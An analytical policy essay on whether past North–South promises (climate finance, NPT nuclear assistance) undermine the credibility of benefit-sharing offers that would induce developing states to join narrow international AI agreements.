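# Broken North–South promises and the credibility of benefit-sharing offers in narrow AI agreements

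## The bargain: accepting AI limits in return for a share of the benefits

Some proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would restrict only activities that might lead to catastrophe, such as training the most powerful systems, and leave the rest of AI policy alone. Such an agreement needs the cooperation of many states that play no part in building those systems. To win them over, some advocates suggest benefit-sharing, which means deliberate efforts to extend AI's economic or social gains to other countries by providing resources, access to systems, or money. Most of the intended recipients are developing states, which negotiate in the United Nations mainly as the Group of 77 and China. Richer countries have made them comparable offers before, on climate, nuclear energy and medicines, and that history may lead developing states to value a new offer less.

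### A state with no frontier developer

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text for halting work on AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The countries asked to accept that halt could include a middle-income country whose universities and banks use AI systems made abroad.

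On joining, the country would have to prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to train a model). The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24, already exceeds that limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. This threshold is low enough that three eight-chip servers in one building exceed it. The country would also have to help locate chips already on its territory and forbid some kinds of AI research.

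A country with no frontier AI company would, by joining, give up privacy over its data centres, some freedom for its researchers, and the option of building such a company later. In return, Scher and colleagues suggest, the coalition could offer "security and access to AI infrastructure for allowed use". A country that stayed out would face export controls on chips and possibly sanctions. At the start, the only members of the Executive Council that runs the agreement would be the United States and China, the two main frontier states (states that host developers of the most capable AI systems), so a country that joined would have no seat from which to insist that the benefits be delivered.

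Its signature matters because a halt by the United States and China alone would last only until the next-closest country caught up, which Scher and colleagues estimate would likely take a couple of years. More countries also become able to catch up over time, because the operations needed for a given capability have historically fallen threefold a year, by their estimate. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10^22 FLOP would produce the capability that takes 10^24 today, though the research restrictions in their draft aim to slow this trend.

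### What a narrow accord contains, and why it is narrow

A narrow accord is an international agreement that covers only catastrophic AI risks and leaves out development, trade and other AI matters. Although its subject matter is narrow, its obligations can be heavy, as they are in the draft above.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found that most of them use similar mechanisms. Rules would apply above a threshold of training computation, which different proposals set between 10^21 and 10^25 FLOP. Auditors would examine the models above the threshold, along with their developers' security and risk management. Chip sellers and cloud providers would report who buys and uses large amounts of computing power, and inspectors would make site visits. The review leaves out labour-market harm, environmental harm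 and global inequality because the proposals do not directly apply to them.

That leaves out much of what many developing states care about. Chatham House, the London policy institute, observes that these states mostly lack frontier AI, depend on technology from the United States or China, and often prioritize access to infrastructure, training data and computing resources over writing their own rules.

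The reasons for keeping an accord narrow are mostly practical. Billions of people already use AI, and a body that tried to govern all of it would be overwhelmed. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) therefore propose that an international regulator concentrate on advanced systems that pose significant global risks. They add that international standard-setting is slow, that small groups of frontier states may have to deal with urgent risks first, and that consensus gets harder as monitoring gets more intrusive. Adding trade and development to the negotiations would give the parties more to disagree about. But Ho and colleagues also warn that a small group, though it decides more easily, may then find it harder to enlist everyone else.

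Scholefield and colleagues report that José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas favour a framework convention over separate treaties on separate AI issues, which they fear would fragment the law. A framework convention is a broad treaty that states fill in later through protocols, as they did with the UN climate convention. It could cover safety, research and benefit-sharing. Benefit-sharing would then be part of the treaty's subject, whereas a narrow agreement offers it in return for accepting limits.

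### Side payments and issue linkage

A side payment is something of value given to a state so that it joins an agreement it would otherwise refuse. Issue linkage means negotiating two subjects together so that states can trade a concession on one for a concession on the other. Security treaties already use both. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear energy as well as inspecting for weapons work, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which supports peaceful chemistry. These benefits give states a reason to join or stay.

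This example uses invented numbers to show how linkage works. Suppose a developing state that accepts the AI limits loses 10 units through inspections and lost options, and gains 4 units of protection from catastrophe. Joining leaves it 6 units worse off, but a frontier state gains 15 from the developing state's membership. Suppose also that access to computing power is worth 9 units to the developing state, and that providing it leaves the frontier state 7 units worse off.

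| Deal | Developing state | Frontier state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI limits alone | −6 | +15 | Developing state refuses |
| Computing access alone | +9 | −7 | Frontier state refuses |
| Both together | +3 | +8 | Both accept |

The developing state loses if it accepts the limits alone, and nobody offers it access alone, so only the linked deal leaves it better off. Replacing the access with a cash payment of between 6 and 15 would also make both sides better off. Computing access does slightly better here because the recipient values it at 2 more than it costs to supply.

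The example favors the bargain by assuming that a state must join to get the 4 units of protection. If the accord goes ahead anyway, a state may get that protection without signing. It would then lose 10 units by joining and gain only 9 from access, so it would be better off staying out. Sanctions on outsiders have the opposite effect because they make staying out less attractive.

### What there is to share, and why anyone would share it

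The fullest account of the options is *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It distinguishes three forms of benefit sharing.

Development resources are the inputs for building and adapting AI: compute (the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems), skilled people, data, and knowledge of training methods. States could pool compute, much as they pool resources for particle physics at CERN, or subsidise cloud services for developers in poorer countries. Each input is worth much less without the others. Chips are of limited use to a country without engineers, and about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access.

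Access to systems means using finished models. People can do this through ordinary applications, through a programming interface that lets local firms build on a model running elsewhere, or by downloading the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Many systems are already nominally available to most of the world, so a government would often be offering a lower price or a better model. In January 2025, a year of ChatGPT's $20-a-month subscription cost at least a fifth of average annual income in low-income countries.

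Financial proceeds are money from companies that give away part of their profits, from aid budgets that governments enlarge by taxing AI profits, or from a global fund that holds shares in AI companies. Recipients can spend the money on anything, not just AI.

The credibility of a bargain also depends on whether the giver can take the benefit back. Justen (2024), in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, notes that a government may struggle to reclaim a financial benefit but can shut off a programming interface, so revocable benefits need more credibility behind them. A provider can also cut off cloud compute, but nobody can recall downloaded model weights. This makes weights dangerous to share, because a model may turn out to help people build weapons. For the most capable systems, a catastrophic-risk agreement therefore has most reason to withhold the kind of access that recipients could trust most.

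Dennis and colleagues also find three motives behind calls for benefit-sharing. The first is inclusive growth, since AI's gains may otherwise go mainly to rich countries and to owners of capital. The second is technological self-determination, a country's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs instead of depending on foreign suppliers. The third is geopolitical. Frontier states may share benefits to get other countries to adopt safety standards, to reduce racing between AI developers, to improve collective security, or to win partners against a rival.

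Only the geopolitical motive makes benefit-sharing a bargaining offer. A government that wants poorer countries to grow or become self-reliant has reason to share benefits whatever agreements they sign, whereas one that wants compliance will make access conditional on it. Dennis and colleagues describe such "Grand Bargain" arrangements and cite "Atoms for Peace", the US programme of the 1950s that promoted peaceful nuclear technology while trying to contain its military use. The condition gives the offer its force, but it is also in tension with self-determination, because the supplier can pressure a country by threatening to revoke access it relies on. A government that shares benefits to win a concession also has less reason to keep sharing once it has won it.

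### The order of moves

As soon as it signs, the recipient has to open its data centres, report its chips and stop the forbidden training runs. The benefits come later, because new computing capacity has to be built and AI profits can't be shared until they exist. By then conditions may have changed, and the payer decides again whether to deliver.

In the numerical example, the frontier state at that moment compares the 7 it would spend with what it would lose by defaulting. It pays if default would drive the developing state out of the accord and it still values that state's membership at 15. It gains by defaulting if the developing state would find it hard to leave, because the chips are already on a register and the sanctions on outsiders are still in place, or if it now values that state's membership at 5. The developing state is then left with its loss of 6. If the developing state foresees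 this, it refuses at the outset, and both sides forgo a deal that would have left the developing state 3 better off and the frontier state 8 better off.

In the bad case, the frontier state lacks a credible commitment, which is a promise that others believe because breaking it would leave the promiser worse off than keeping it. Good intentions at signing are not enough, because a later government may not share them.

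The 2015 Iran nuclear deal is a security precedent for a promised benefit being withdrawn while the other side was still complying. Iran limited its nuclear programme and accepted extensive inspection in exchange for relief from economic sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. The Trump administration objected that the deal was too weak on the nuclear programme and ignored Iran's missiles and its role in regional conflicts. Wasil and colleagues recount that Iran at first continued to comply, as IAEA reports confirmed, but cut back its compliance as the sanctions tightened. The deal differs from a development promise because it was between adversaries. Iran could also resume what it had stopped, whereas a state whose main concession is disclosing where its chips are cannot take that information back.

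AI may make the problem worse than it was in older treaties. Justen argues that a state far enough ahead in AI might be able to abandon nearly any commitment with few consequences, because its wealth and military technology would shield it from retaliation. This is speculative, but if other governments believe it, they may turn down even deals they would like to have. Dennis and colleagues add that a broken promise can leave a recipient worse off than when it started, because a country that planned around foreign AI may have neglected its own and become more dependent.

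Paying first would only move the risk to the other side, since the recipient could then take the benefit and leave.

### Past promises as a hypothesis

A government that cannot observe the future incentives of the country making an offer may look at what similar countries did before. It may then discount the offer because the benefits could arrive late, reduced or not at all. Writers on AI often assume that governments do this. Dennis and colleagues expect recipients to be sceptical, partly because so few rich countries meet the UN aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income; five of 31 exceeded it in 2023. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, call the history of benefit-sharing mixed and cite genetic resources and outer space, where poorer countries saw little of the promised gain. Justen expects other states to consider the US track record when they weigh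 its offers.

These expectations have not been tested, and the hypothesis that broken promises lower the value of AI offers could well be wrong. Governments may judge an offer by the provider's present interests and give little weight to its past conduct. They may bring up old grievances to get better terms in a deal they would have accepted anyway. The providers also differ somewhat. Developed countries made the climate finance promise, and China was not among them, but it would be one of the two main providers of AI benefits.

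Three past promises can help test this bargain. Developed countries set a goal of $100 billion a year in climate finance for developing states. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons offered help with peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS) allowed governments to override drug patents under certain conditions. The nuclear treaty is the most similar to a narrow AI agreement because it puts the limits and the promised benefits in one text. Scher and colleagues modelled their preamble on it, including its principle that the peaceful benefits of the technology should be available to all parties.

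## The $100 billion climate finance goal

The climate finance promise is the easiest of the three to check because it specified a sum and a date. Developed countries committed to mobilising $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing states cut emissions (mitigation) and cope with the effects of warming (adaptation). By the official count, they reached that amount in 2022, two years late. Critics value that year's money at less than a third of the official figure. Both calculations are defensible because governments never agreed on how to count.

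### What governments agreed at Copenhagen and Cancún

A few national leaders settled the main terms of the deal on the last day of the UN climate conference in Copenhagen in December 2009. According to C2ES's *15th Session of the Conference of the Parties*, negotiators then needed most of another day to find a procedure for formalising it over the bitter objections of a few governments.

In paragraph 8 of the UNFCCC's *Copenhagen Accord* (2009), developed countries "commit to a goal" of jointly raising $100 billion a year by 2020. They make this commitment "in the context of meaningful mitigation actions and transparency on implementation". That phrase makes the money part of a bargain, because elsewhere in the Accord developing states agree to act on emissions and to let others examine their reports. The money could come from public or private sources, directly from governments or through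 international institutions.

At Cancún a year later, governments repeated the goal in almost the same words, this time in a formal decision, and set up a Green Climate Fund to handle some of the money. The Associated Press (2010) noted that the decision named no specific sources of finance. Devpolicy Blog's *Cancun conclusions on climate finance* (2010) reported that negotiators also put off the question of whether $100 billion would be enough.

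The commitment was joint and no country had its own share, so no single government could be in default. Neither text had a rule on whether a loan counts in full or only for the part that is effectively a gift. The Accord calls for "new and additional" climate funding in general and applies the same words to a smaller pledge of about $30 billion for 2010–2012, but they don't appear in the sentence on the $100 billion. There is also no baseline year for judging what is new.

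On measurement, the Accord refers to guidelines that the climate conference would adopt, without giving the job to anyone. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a club of mostly rich countries, took it on in 2015. It did so at the request of donor countries, as the OECD itself states. As for default, the Accord has no penalty, no duty to make up a missed year, and no release for developing states from what they had agreed to do in return. (The climate convention itself does tie their action to finance.)

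### The official count

The OECD's *Climate Finance Provided and Mobilised by Developed Countries in 2013-2024* calculates the total by adding four streams: money that donor governments provide directly, money from development banks and climate funds, export credits for climate-related goods, and private investment that public money helped bring in. Loans count at face value, but only part of the development banks' lending is included because these banks also have shareholders in developing countries. The share is 71.3 per cent for the World Bank's main lending arm.

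The table gives the results in billions of dollars. The last column is a conversion at US consumer prices.

| Year | Official count | Above or below 100 | Running balance | Count in 2009 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 83.3 | −16.7 | −16.7 | 69.1 |
| 2021 | 89.6 | −10.4 | −27.1 | 70.9 |
| 2022 | 115.9 | +15.9 | −11.2 | 85.0 |
| 2023 | 132.8 | +32.8 | +21.6 | 93.5 |
| 2024 | 136.7 | +36.7 | +58.3 | 93.5 |

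Governments had extended the goal to cover every year through 2025. Mitchell and Wickstead (2024), in *Has the $100 Billion Climate Goal Been Reached?*, point out that this gives some basis for treating the early shortfalls as arrears that later surpluses would pay down. On that view, developed countries owed $27.1 billion at the end of 2021 and had cleared the debt by the end of 2023. However, no agreement provides for offsetting shortfalls this way, and later payments can't prevent climate damage that has already happened.

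Adjusting for inflation makes the record look worse, though how much worse depends on the starting date. US consumer prices rose by about 46 per cent between 2009 and 2024. If the $100 billion was meant to keep its 2009 purchasing power, the 2024 target would have been about $146 billion, and developed countries have missed the goal in every year so far. That test is harsh, since negotiators setting a sum eleven years ahead presumably expect some inflation. It may be fairer to adjust only from 2020, when the sum fell due. In 2020 dollars, climate finance from 2020 to 2024 totalled about $497 billion against $500 billion owed, so developed countries had almost made up the earlier shortfall by the end of 2024. Without adjusting for inflation, they had comfortably made it up a year earlier.

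The choice of currency also matters, because many donors budget in euros or yen and the dollar rose over the period. Mitchell and Wickstead used the OECD's price series to deflate climate and development finance combined, and found that the increase since 2009 was almost the same in real terms as in nominal terms. They suggest that the stronger dollar offset inflation. Inflation therefore matters more to a recipient that buys equipment at dollar prices than to the donors.

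### How $116 billion becomes $28–35 billion

A much lower figure for 2022 appears in Oxfam's *Climate Finance Shadow Report 2025* (2025), which the charity wrote with CARE, another aid organisation. They estimate the real value of that year's finance at $28–35 billion. The underlying calculation is by Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues (2024), in *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2024 Update*, who tried to measure what developed countries actually gave up for the sake of climate action. This is how the two counts compare, in billions of dollars:

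| Channel, 2022 | Official count | Estimated donor effort |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from governments | 41.0 | 16.5–23.4 |
| Development banks | 46.9 | 10.3 |
| Climate funds and other institutions | 3.7 | 1.1–1.3 |
| Export credits | 2.4 | 0 |
| Private money | 21.9 | not counted |
| Total | 115.9 | 27.9–34.9 |

Excluding private investment and export credits removes $24.3 billion and leaves $91.6 billion of public money. The argument for excluding them is that private investors expect a return and are not assisting anyone, and that export credits are a commercial instrument.

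The next adjustment is for climate relevance. Donors tag each project according to whether climate is its principal aim, a significant but secondary aim, or not an aim. Each donor then decides what share of a secondary-aim project to report as climate finance, and these shares range from 30 to 100 per cent. For a $10 million road with better drainage against floods, one donor would report $3 million and another the full $10 million. For a project like this, where adaptation is a secondary aim and mitigation is not an aim, Kowalzig and colleagues count 30 per cent in their low estimate and at most 50 per cent in their high one. If adaptation and mitigation are both secondary aims, the high estimate can reach 100 per cent. If climate is the principal aim, they count 85 to 100 per cent. They make no deduction for the development banks, which use a different system, so their method is generous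 there.

Most of the gap comes from how loans are counted. A loan's grant equivalent is the part that is in effect a gift, calculated as the amount lent minus the present value of the repayments.

Suppose a government lends $100 million for ten years at 1 per cent interest, with the principal due at the end. The loan officially counts as $100 million of climate finance. If the lender borrows at 4 per cent a year, the repayments are worth about $76 million today, so the gift is about $24 million. If the loan charged 4 per cent interest, it would include no gift but would still count as $100 million.

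The discount rate greatly affects how much of a loan counts as a gift. The OECD's grant-equivalent method for aid statistics uses fixed rates of 6 to 9 per cent, depending on how poor the borrower is. At its 7 per cent rate for lower-middle-income countries, the same loan contains a gift of $42 million. Kowalzig and colleagues consider those rates too high, and instead use each donor's actual borrowing cost plus up to three percentage points for the risk that the borrower will not repay. They found that donors' cheap loans in 2022 were on average 22 per cent gift, compared with 52 per cent by the OECD method. For France the figures were 5 and 34 per cent.

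Even with the OECD's discount rates, the 2022 total is $35–43.7 billion, still far below $100 billion. *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update* (Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues, 2026) estimates $31–42.5 billion for 2023 and $32.5–44.5 billion for 2024. The two methods now give closer results because market interest rates have risen. The update also examines loans on near-market terms, which the earlier estimates counted as zero. Some of these loans are worth less than zero. The World Bank's main arm, for example, could expect a small profit on its 2024 climate loans, even after allowing for defaults.

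Oxfam's figure measures the cost to donors, which can be quite different from the benefit to recipients. A government that would pay 10 per cent on the bond market gains a great deal from a development-bank loan at 5 per cent, even if the bank makes money on it. The Accord also expressly allowed private finance, so a count that leaves it out is stricter than the promise. Kowalzig and colleagues accept that the reported figures are not wrong and fit the method that developed countries agreed among themselves, but they object that this method hides how little the donors are paying.

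### Loans, poor countries and fair shares

Loans made up 73 per cent of public climate finance in 2023 and 67 per cent in 2024, according to *OECD climate finance report confirms increasing reliance on private sector and loans*, a commentary by Eurodad, a European network that campaigns on debt. Development banks and other multilateral lenders relied on loans most, for about 90 per cent of their climate finance, and only around a quarter of those loans had better-than-market terms. Oxfam and CARE estimate that developing countries will repay $80–88 billion on the $62 billion they borrowed for climate purposes in 2022.

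Low-income countries get little of the money. The OECD reports that their total fell from $11.1 billion in 2022 to $8.4 billion in 2023, then recovered to $9.6 billion in 2024. That was 7 per cent of the 2024 total. But they get better terms. Grants were about 65 per cent of their public climate finance between 2016 and 2024, as Down To Earth's *Developed economies deliver $136.7 billion in climate finance in 2024* notes from the same data, compared with 29 per cent for all developing countries in 2024. Low-income countries may therefore remember this promise differently from middle-income ones, which got more money but have to pay it back.

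Donors also differ in how much of their climate finance they give as grants. In 2021–22 Denmark, the Netherlands and Switzerland gave all of their direct climate finance as grants, while Japan gave 13 per cent and France 5 per cent. Because the goal was joint, no official scale shows which donors have fallen behind. By the estimates in the 2026 update, Germany's direct effort in 2024 was worth $3.0–5.1 billion and that of the United States $2.1–3.5 billion, though the US economy was about six times as large. At the midpoints, Germany did roughly nine times as much relative to the size of its economy. This rough comparison leaves out what each country paid in through development banks, and a scale based on past emissions would give a different answer from one based on income.

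### Was the money new?

How much of the climate finance was additional depends almost entirely on the baseline. Mitchell and Wickstead, of the Center for Global Development, a think tank, compared all relevant development and climate finance in 2009 and 2022 and found that the total had grown by $67.2 billion. They estimated 2022 climate finance at $106.8 billion (the official figure was higher), so 63 per cent of it was additional to what donors were already providing. The other 37 per cent was existing finance that donors had redirected or relabelled. But the total fell from 0.45 to 0.44 per cent of donors' national income, so by that measure donors as a group made no extra effort.

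CARE used a stricter baseline, counting climate finance as additional only if the donor had already met the UN's 0.7 per cent aid target. By that measure, 7 per cent of the climate finance reported for 2011–2020 was new and additional.

In 2022, when donors first passed $100 billion, direct climate finance rose by an estimated $9.7 billion. Total bilateral assistance also rose, but the growth was in support for Ukraine, and very little of that had a climate purpose. Excluding Ukraine and the cost of hosting refugees in donor countries, bilateral assistance fell by $7.3 billion. Climate finance rose because donors assigned it a larger share of this shrinking sum. For a government that already received aid, some of the new climate money was probably relabelled development aid.

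### A late promise kept, or one kept on paper

Mathias Cormann, the secretary-general of the OECD, holds that developed countries have kept their word. He described the third year in a row above $100 billion as "showing clear commitment" to developing economies. The OECD's *Developed countries exceed USD 100 billion climate finance goal* (2026) adds that they beat the goal by a growing margin. They did reach $100 billion earlier than the OECD's forecasts suggested, and the agreed wording does not exclude loans or private investment.

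Oxfam and Eurodad dispute the official accounting of climate finance. In *Rich countries exaggerating "true value" of climate finance by about $100 billion*, Oxfam's climate policy lead, Mariana Paoli, accuses rich countries of "creating the illusion of solidarity". Eurodad objects that the official method reflects the donors' perspective because it includes export credits and counts loans at face value.

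Sehr Raheja, of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi, takes a position between these that may be closer to how recipients see it. She told Down To Earth that developed countries have met the target, but that "a two-year delay is significant" and undermines trust, and that the reliance on loans makes it worse. She is one analyst and does not represent a government, but her complaint about the lateness and quality of the finance would hold even if every official figure were right.

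Cormann has the better case on the wording, because developed countries did deliver the sum, though late, under rules that the text permitted. But governments that took the promise to mean $100 billion of extra help got perhaps a third of that in donor effort, and some of that third was not extra. An AI accord with a similar clause would risk the same result. A frontier state that promised $1 billion of compute a year could count cloud credits at list price, loans to buy chips from its own companies, and data centres that private firms would have built anyway.

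### The $300 billion goal and shrinking aid budgets

Governments agreed on a successor to the $100 billion goal at the 2024 climate conference in Baku. Finance for developing countries is to reach at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead", and all actors are to work towards $1.3 trillion a year from all sources. The group of least developed countries called the outcome a staggering betrayal.

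The new goal is looser than the old one in some ways. Kowalzig and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what proportion "taking the lead" requires, or whether voluntary contributions from one developing country to another count. All development-bank finance will now count, including the part that belongs to developing-country shareholders. In 2024 that part was $20.8 billion, so this change alone lifts the starting point from about $137 billion to $157 billion without anyone paying more. With inflation at 2 per cent, $300 billion in 2035 would buy what $241 billion bought in 2024. One improvement is that a committee of the climate convention, on which developing states sit, will report on progress every two years from 2028.

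Free Malaysia Today's *Rich nations topped US$100bil climate finance goal again in 2023, 2024* (2026) describes developed countries' push to add contributors such as China and Saudi Arabia, which count as developing under the convention but have since become wealthy. Who should contribute would be an even more pressing question for AI, with China as a main supplier.

Oxfam and CARE cite OECD figures showing that development aid fell by 9 per cent in 2024 and was projected to fall by a further 9–17 per cent in 2025. From these they projected that public climate finance would fall to about $87 billion in 2024 and $72–79 billion in 2025. The 2024 projection was too low, as the official figure for direct and multilateral public finance was about $102 billion. But bilateral finance, which donors control most directly, fell by $6.3 billion, or 12 per cent. Total climate finance would have fallen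 in 2024 without a $7.6 billion rise in private investment.

The OECD does not expect to have figures for 2025 before 2027. If public finance fell by as much as 17 per cent and private investment held steady, the official total would still be close to $120 billion. Developed countries could therefore cut aid sharply in 2025, the goal's last year, and still officially meet the goal.

The United States has withdrawn further than other donors. In January 2025 President Trump ordered withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, and rescinded the government's international climate finance plan. The OECD projected that spending by USAID, the main US aid agency, would fall by 38 to 82 per cent in 2025. The direct loss to climate finance is smaller than the size of the US economy would suggest, because the United States was giving comparatively little. The withdrawal may matter more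 as a precedent. The joint goal assigned no specific share to the United States, so a new president could end its contribution without breaching one.

### Antalya

The latest climate conference, COP31, ended in Antalya, Turkey, on 22 November 2026 without a cover decision, the overarching text that usually carries a conference's main political conclusions. Finance was one of the subjects in dispute, but accounts of the final days mostly trace the collapse to a cause other than old broken promises.

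According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the proposed "Antalya pact" lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or scaling up climate finance. The European Union, the United Kingdom and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours. Many developing countries criticised the lack of progress on finance, including the failure to decide on a proposed $120 billion adaptation target. Das's *COP31 ends with no major deal* (2026) also reports that the final draft did not recognise a need to move away from fossil fuels, though it reaffirmed the 1.5°C temperature goal.

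Chatterjee and Kung (2026) give a more detailed account in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*. Their publisher, Third World Network, is an advocacy organisation that generally supports developing countries' positions, and they rely partly on unnamed sources. They report that the EU threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels. Some small island states and least developed countries joined the EU in telling the conference presidency they would reject a text without this reference. Large developing-country blocs, including the Arab Group and the African Group, opposed the reference. In the closing session, many developing countries said they would have adopted the pact despite its shortcomings, above all on climate finance.

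The two accounts differ on who was to blame but agree on who rejected the text. The EU and the UK were among those who rejected it, and they were not seeking a text that asked them for more money, so fossil fuels are the main explanation for the rejection. Finance may also have influenced the vulnerable countries that rejected the draft, since it was weak on both subjects and Carbon Brief does not separate their reasons. But most of the states with the strongest grievance about money were still ready to sign.

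Developing states' readiness to accept the pact is only weak evidence against the idea that a poor record makes them walk away from the next deal, because the pact asked little of them. They refused the commitment on fossil fuels, which would have demanded a great deal of some of them. A credible offer of finance might have changed some minds, particularly among poorer countries that hope to develop their own gas. It seems less likely to have moved the large oil exporters in the Arab Group, which would have objected even if developed countries had paid in full and on time.

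## Peaceful nuclear assistance under the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The promise of peaceful nuclear assistance is older than the promise of climate finance and much harder to audit. Governments never specified an amount, so nobody can calculate a shortfall as the OECD and Oxfam do for climate finance. The evidence on whether governments kept the promise comes from a small assistance fund, which they have funded almost in full, and from decades of decisions about which countries could buy reactors and fuel.

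### What Article IV obliges anyone to do

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties. Five are nuclear-weapon states under the treaty: the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom. The others renounce nuclear weapons under Article II. Under Article III, they accept IAEA inspections, known as safeguards, to verify that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Pandey (2026), in *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy' Dilemma?*, describes two rewards for this restraint: cooperation on civilian nuclear energy under Article IV, and eventual disarmament by the five under Article VI.

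The first paragraph of Article IV protects the "inalienable right" of every party to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, "without discrimination", provided that the party respects the ban on weapons. In the second, the parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Those "in a position to do so" also agree to help develop peaceful uses, especially in states without nuclear weapons.

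This wording doesn't commit any government to a specific action. A supplier can facilitate trade in reactors without supplying any. Each supplier judges for itself what is possible and whether it is in a position to help. The article sets no amount or date and names no suppliers, so a developing state can't work out what it is owed or by whom.

The inspection duty is much more exact. Article III gives a state 18 months from the start of negotiations to bring its safeguards agreement into force. A state that believes it has received too little assistance has no right to suspend inspections. It can leave the treaty on three months' notice, but only by declaring that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

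Governments also disagree about what the "inalienable right" in Article IV covers, because the article does not mention enrichment or reprocessing. Enrichment raises the share of the uranium isotope that reactors burn, and further enrichment produces material for a bomb. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel, and the plutonium can be used in reactor fuel or in bombs. Iran holds that the right includes enrichment, while the United States argued at the treaty's 2005 review conference that the right is not unconditional.

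A March 2017 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, notes that the treaty does not prohibit uranium enrichment or reprocessing if a country permits monitoring. Still, the United States has spent decades trying to keep even its closest partners from acquiring either technology. In 2004 President George W. Bush asked the main suppliers to refuse to sell them to any state that did not already have working plants. That would have divided the treaty's members into those that had built such plants early and those that had not, which is hard to reconcile with the treaty's phrase "without discrimination".

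### A small fund that governments almost always pay

The main multilateral channel for assistance is the IAEA's Technical Cooperation Fund. It pays for training, expert advice and equipment in areas such as cancer treatment, pest control and groundwater management. The fund is far too small to build power stations. Its target for 2024 was €96 million, while one large reactor costs several billion euros.

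Contributions are voluntary, and the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Fund Allocation for 2025* (2024) only "urges" members to make them. But every member has a suggested share based on the UN's scale for dividing costs. In 2024 the United States' share was 25 per cent, China's 14.7 per cent and Japan's 7.7 per cent. The IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025) lists what each country pledged and paid. The table shows selected years, in millions of euros. Extrabudgetary money is donated outside the fund, often for projects that the donor chooses.

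| Year | Fund target | Share of target paid | Extrabudgetary money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 84.5 | 93.5% | 18.7 |
| 2019 | 86.2 | 95.4% | 12.3 |
| 2020 | 88.1 | 92.4% | 44.1 |
| 2021 | 89.6 | 95.5% | 23.5 |
| 2024 | 96.0 | 95.0% | 34.1 |
| 2025 | 98.0 | 99.6% | lower than in 2024 |

In 2024, 111 members paid their full share or more, 16 paid part and 50 paid nothing. The shares of those 50 added up to less than 4 per cent of the target, and Spain's was more than half of that. Most of the others are poor or very small countries.

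The 2025 result is more striking. If the US share was again about a quarter, the United States must have paid nearly all of it for the fund to reach 99.6 per cent, unless other countries overpaid by a lot. That was also a year of deep cuts to US foreign aid. One possible reason is that the fund has a published share for each country, which the $100 billion climate goal lacked, so everyone can see who has not paid. Another is that the sums are tiny relative to the US budget. The NPT also gives the United States a security interest in keeping the IAEA's members content.

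### Why 99.6 per cent did not satisfy the Group of 77

In a June 2026 statement to the IAEA's Board of Governors, the G-77 and China (2026) welcomed the improved payment rate but complained that the programme's resources were still not "sufficient, assured and predictable". The rate can improve without resources becoming sufficient, because it only measures contributions against a target that donors help to set.

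Whether the money is sufficient depends on the size of the target, which rose by about 14 per cent between 2016 and 2024. Consumer prices in the euro area rose by roughly a quarter, so the target's purchasing power fell by about a tenth, while the number of countries receiving help grew. The Group objects that neither money nor staff has kept pace, and finds this "all the more striking" compared with the funds for the IAEA's other work.

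Funding for nuclear assistance is not assured because contributions are voluntary. The IAEA's inspections are funded mainly from its regular budget, which comes from assessed contributions that each state must pay according to an agreed scale. A member that falls two years behind on these loses its vote. The sanction for not paying into the voluntary fund is weaker. According to Getmansky's *Who Gets What from IOs*, the IAEA gives preference in allocating assistance to members with a good payment record. This can hurt a developing state that wants a radiotherapy machine, but it has little effect on the rich countries that contribute most, because they never apply for help.

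The programme's growing reliance on extrabudgetary gifts makes its funding less predictable. These gifts made up 15 per cent of its resources in 2015 and 25 per cent in 2024. They more than tripled in 2020, then nearly halved in 2021. Spending has also been erratic, with assistance to individual countries falling by a third in real terms between 2010 and 2011, according to Getmansky's figures. The Group complains that even when money is available, some countries delay or refuse exports of equipment and deny visas to trainees and experts from developing countries.

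Developing and developed countries disagree about what the programme is for. Developing countries regard it as development aid. Developed countries, in Getmansky's account, see it as a side payment for letting the IAEA concentrate on inspections and safety. The allocation of assistance partly fits this second view. Among countries whose policy preferences differed from those of the United States, a state was more likely to get assistance if it sat on the IAEA's board or had accepted tougher inspections. Neither factor raised the chances of countries that already agreed with the United States.

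The data cover only the assistance countries received, so a country that never applied looks the same as one the IAEA turned down. In one public refusal, the IAEA denied Iran's 2006 request for safety-related help with a research reactor because of proliferation concerns. The Group of 77 rejects any such conditions on assistance as inconsistent with the IAEA's statute.

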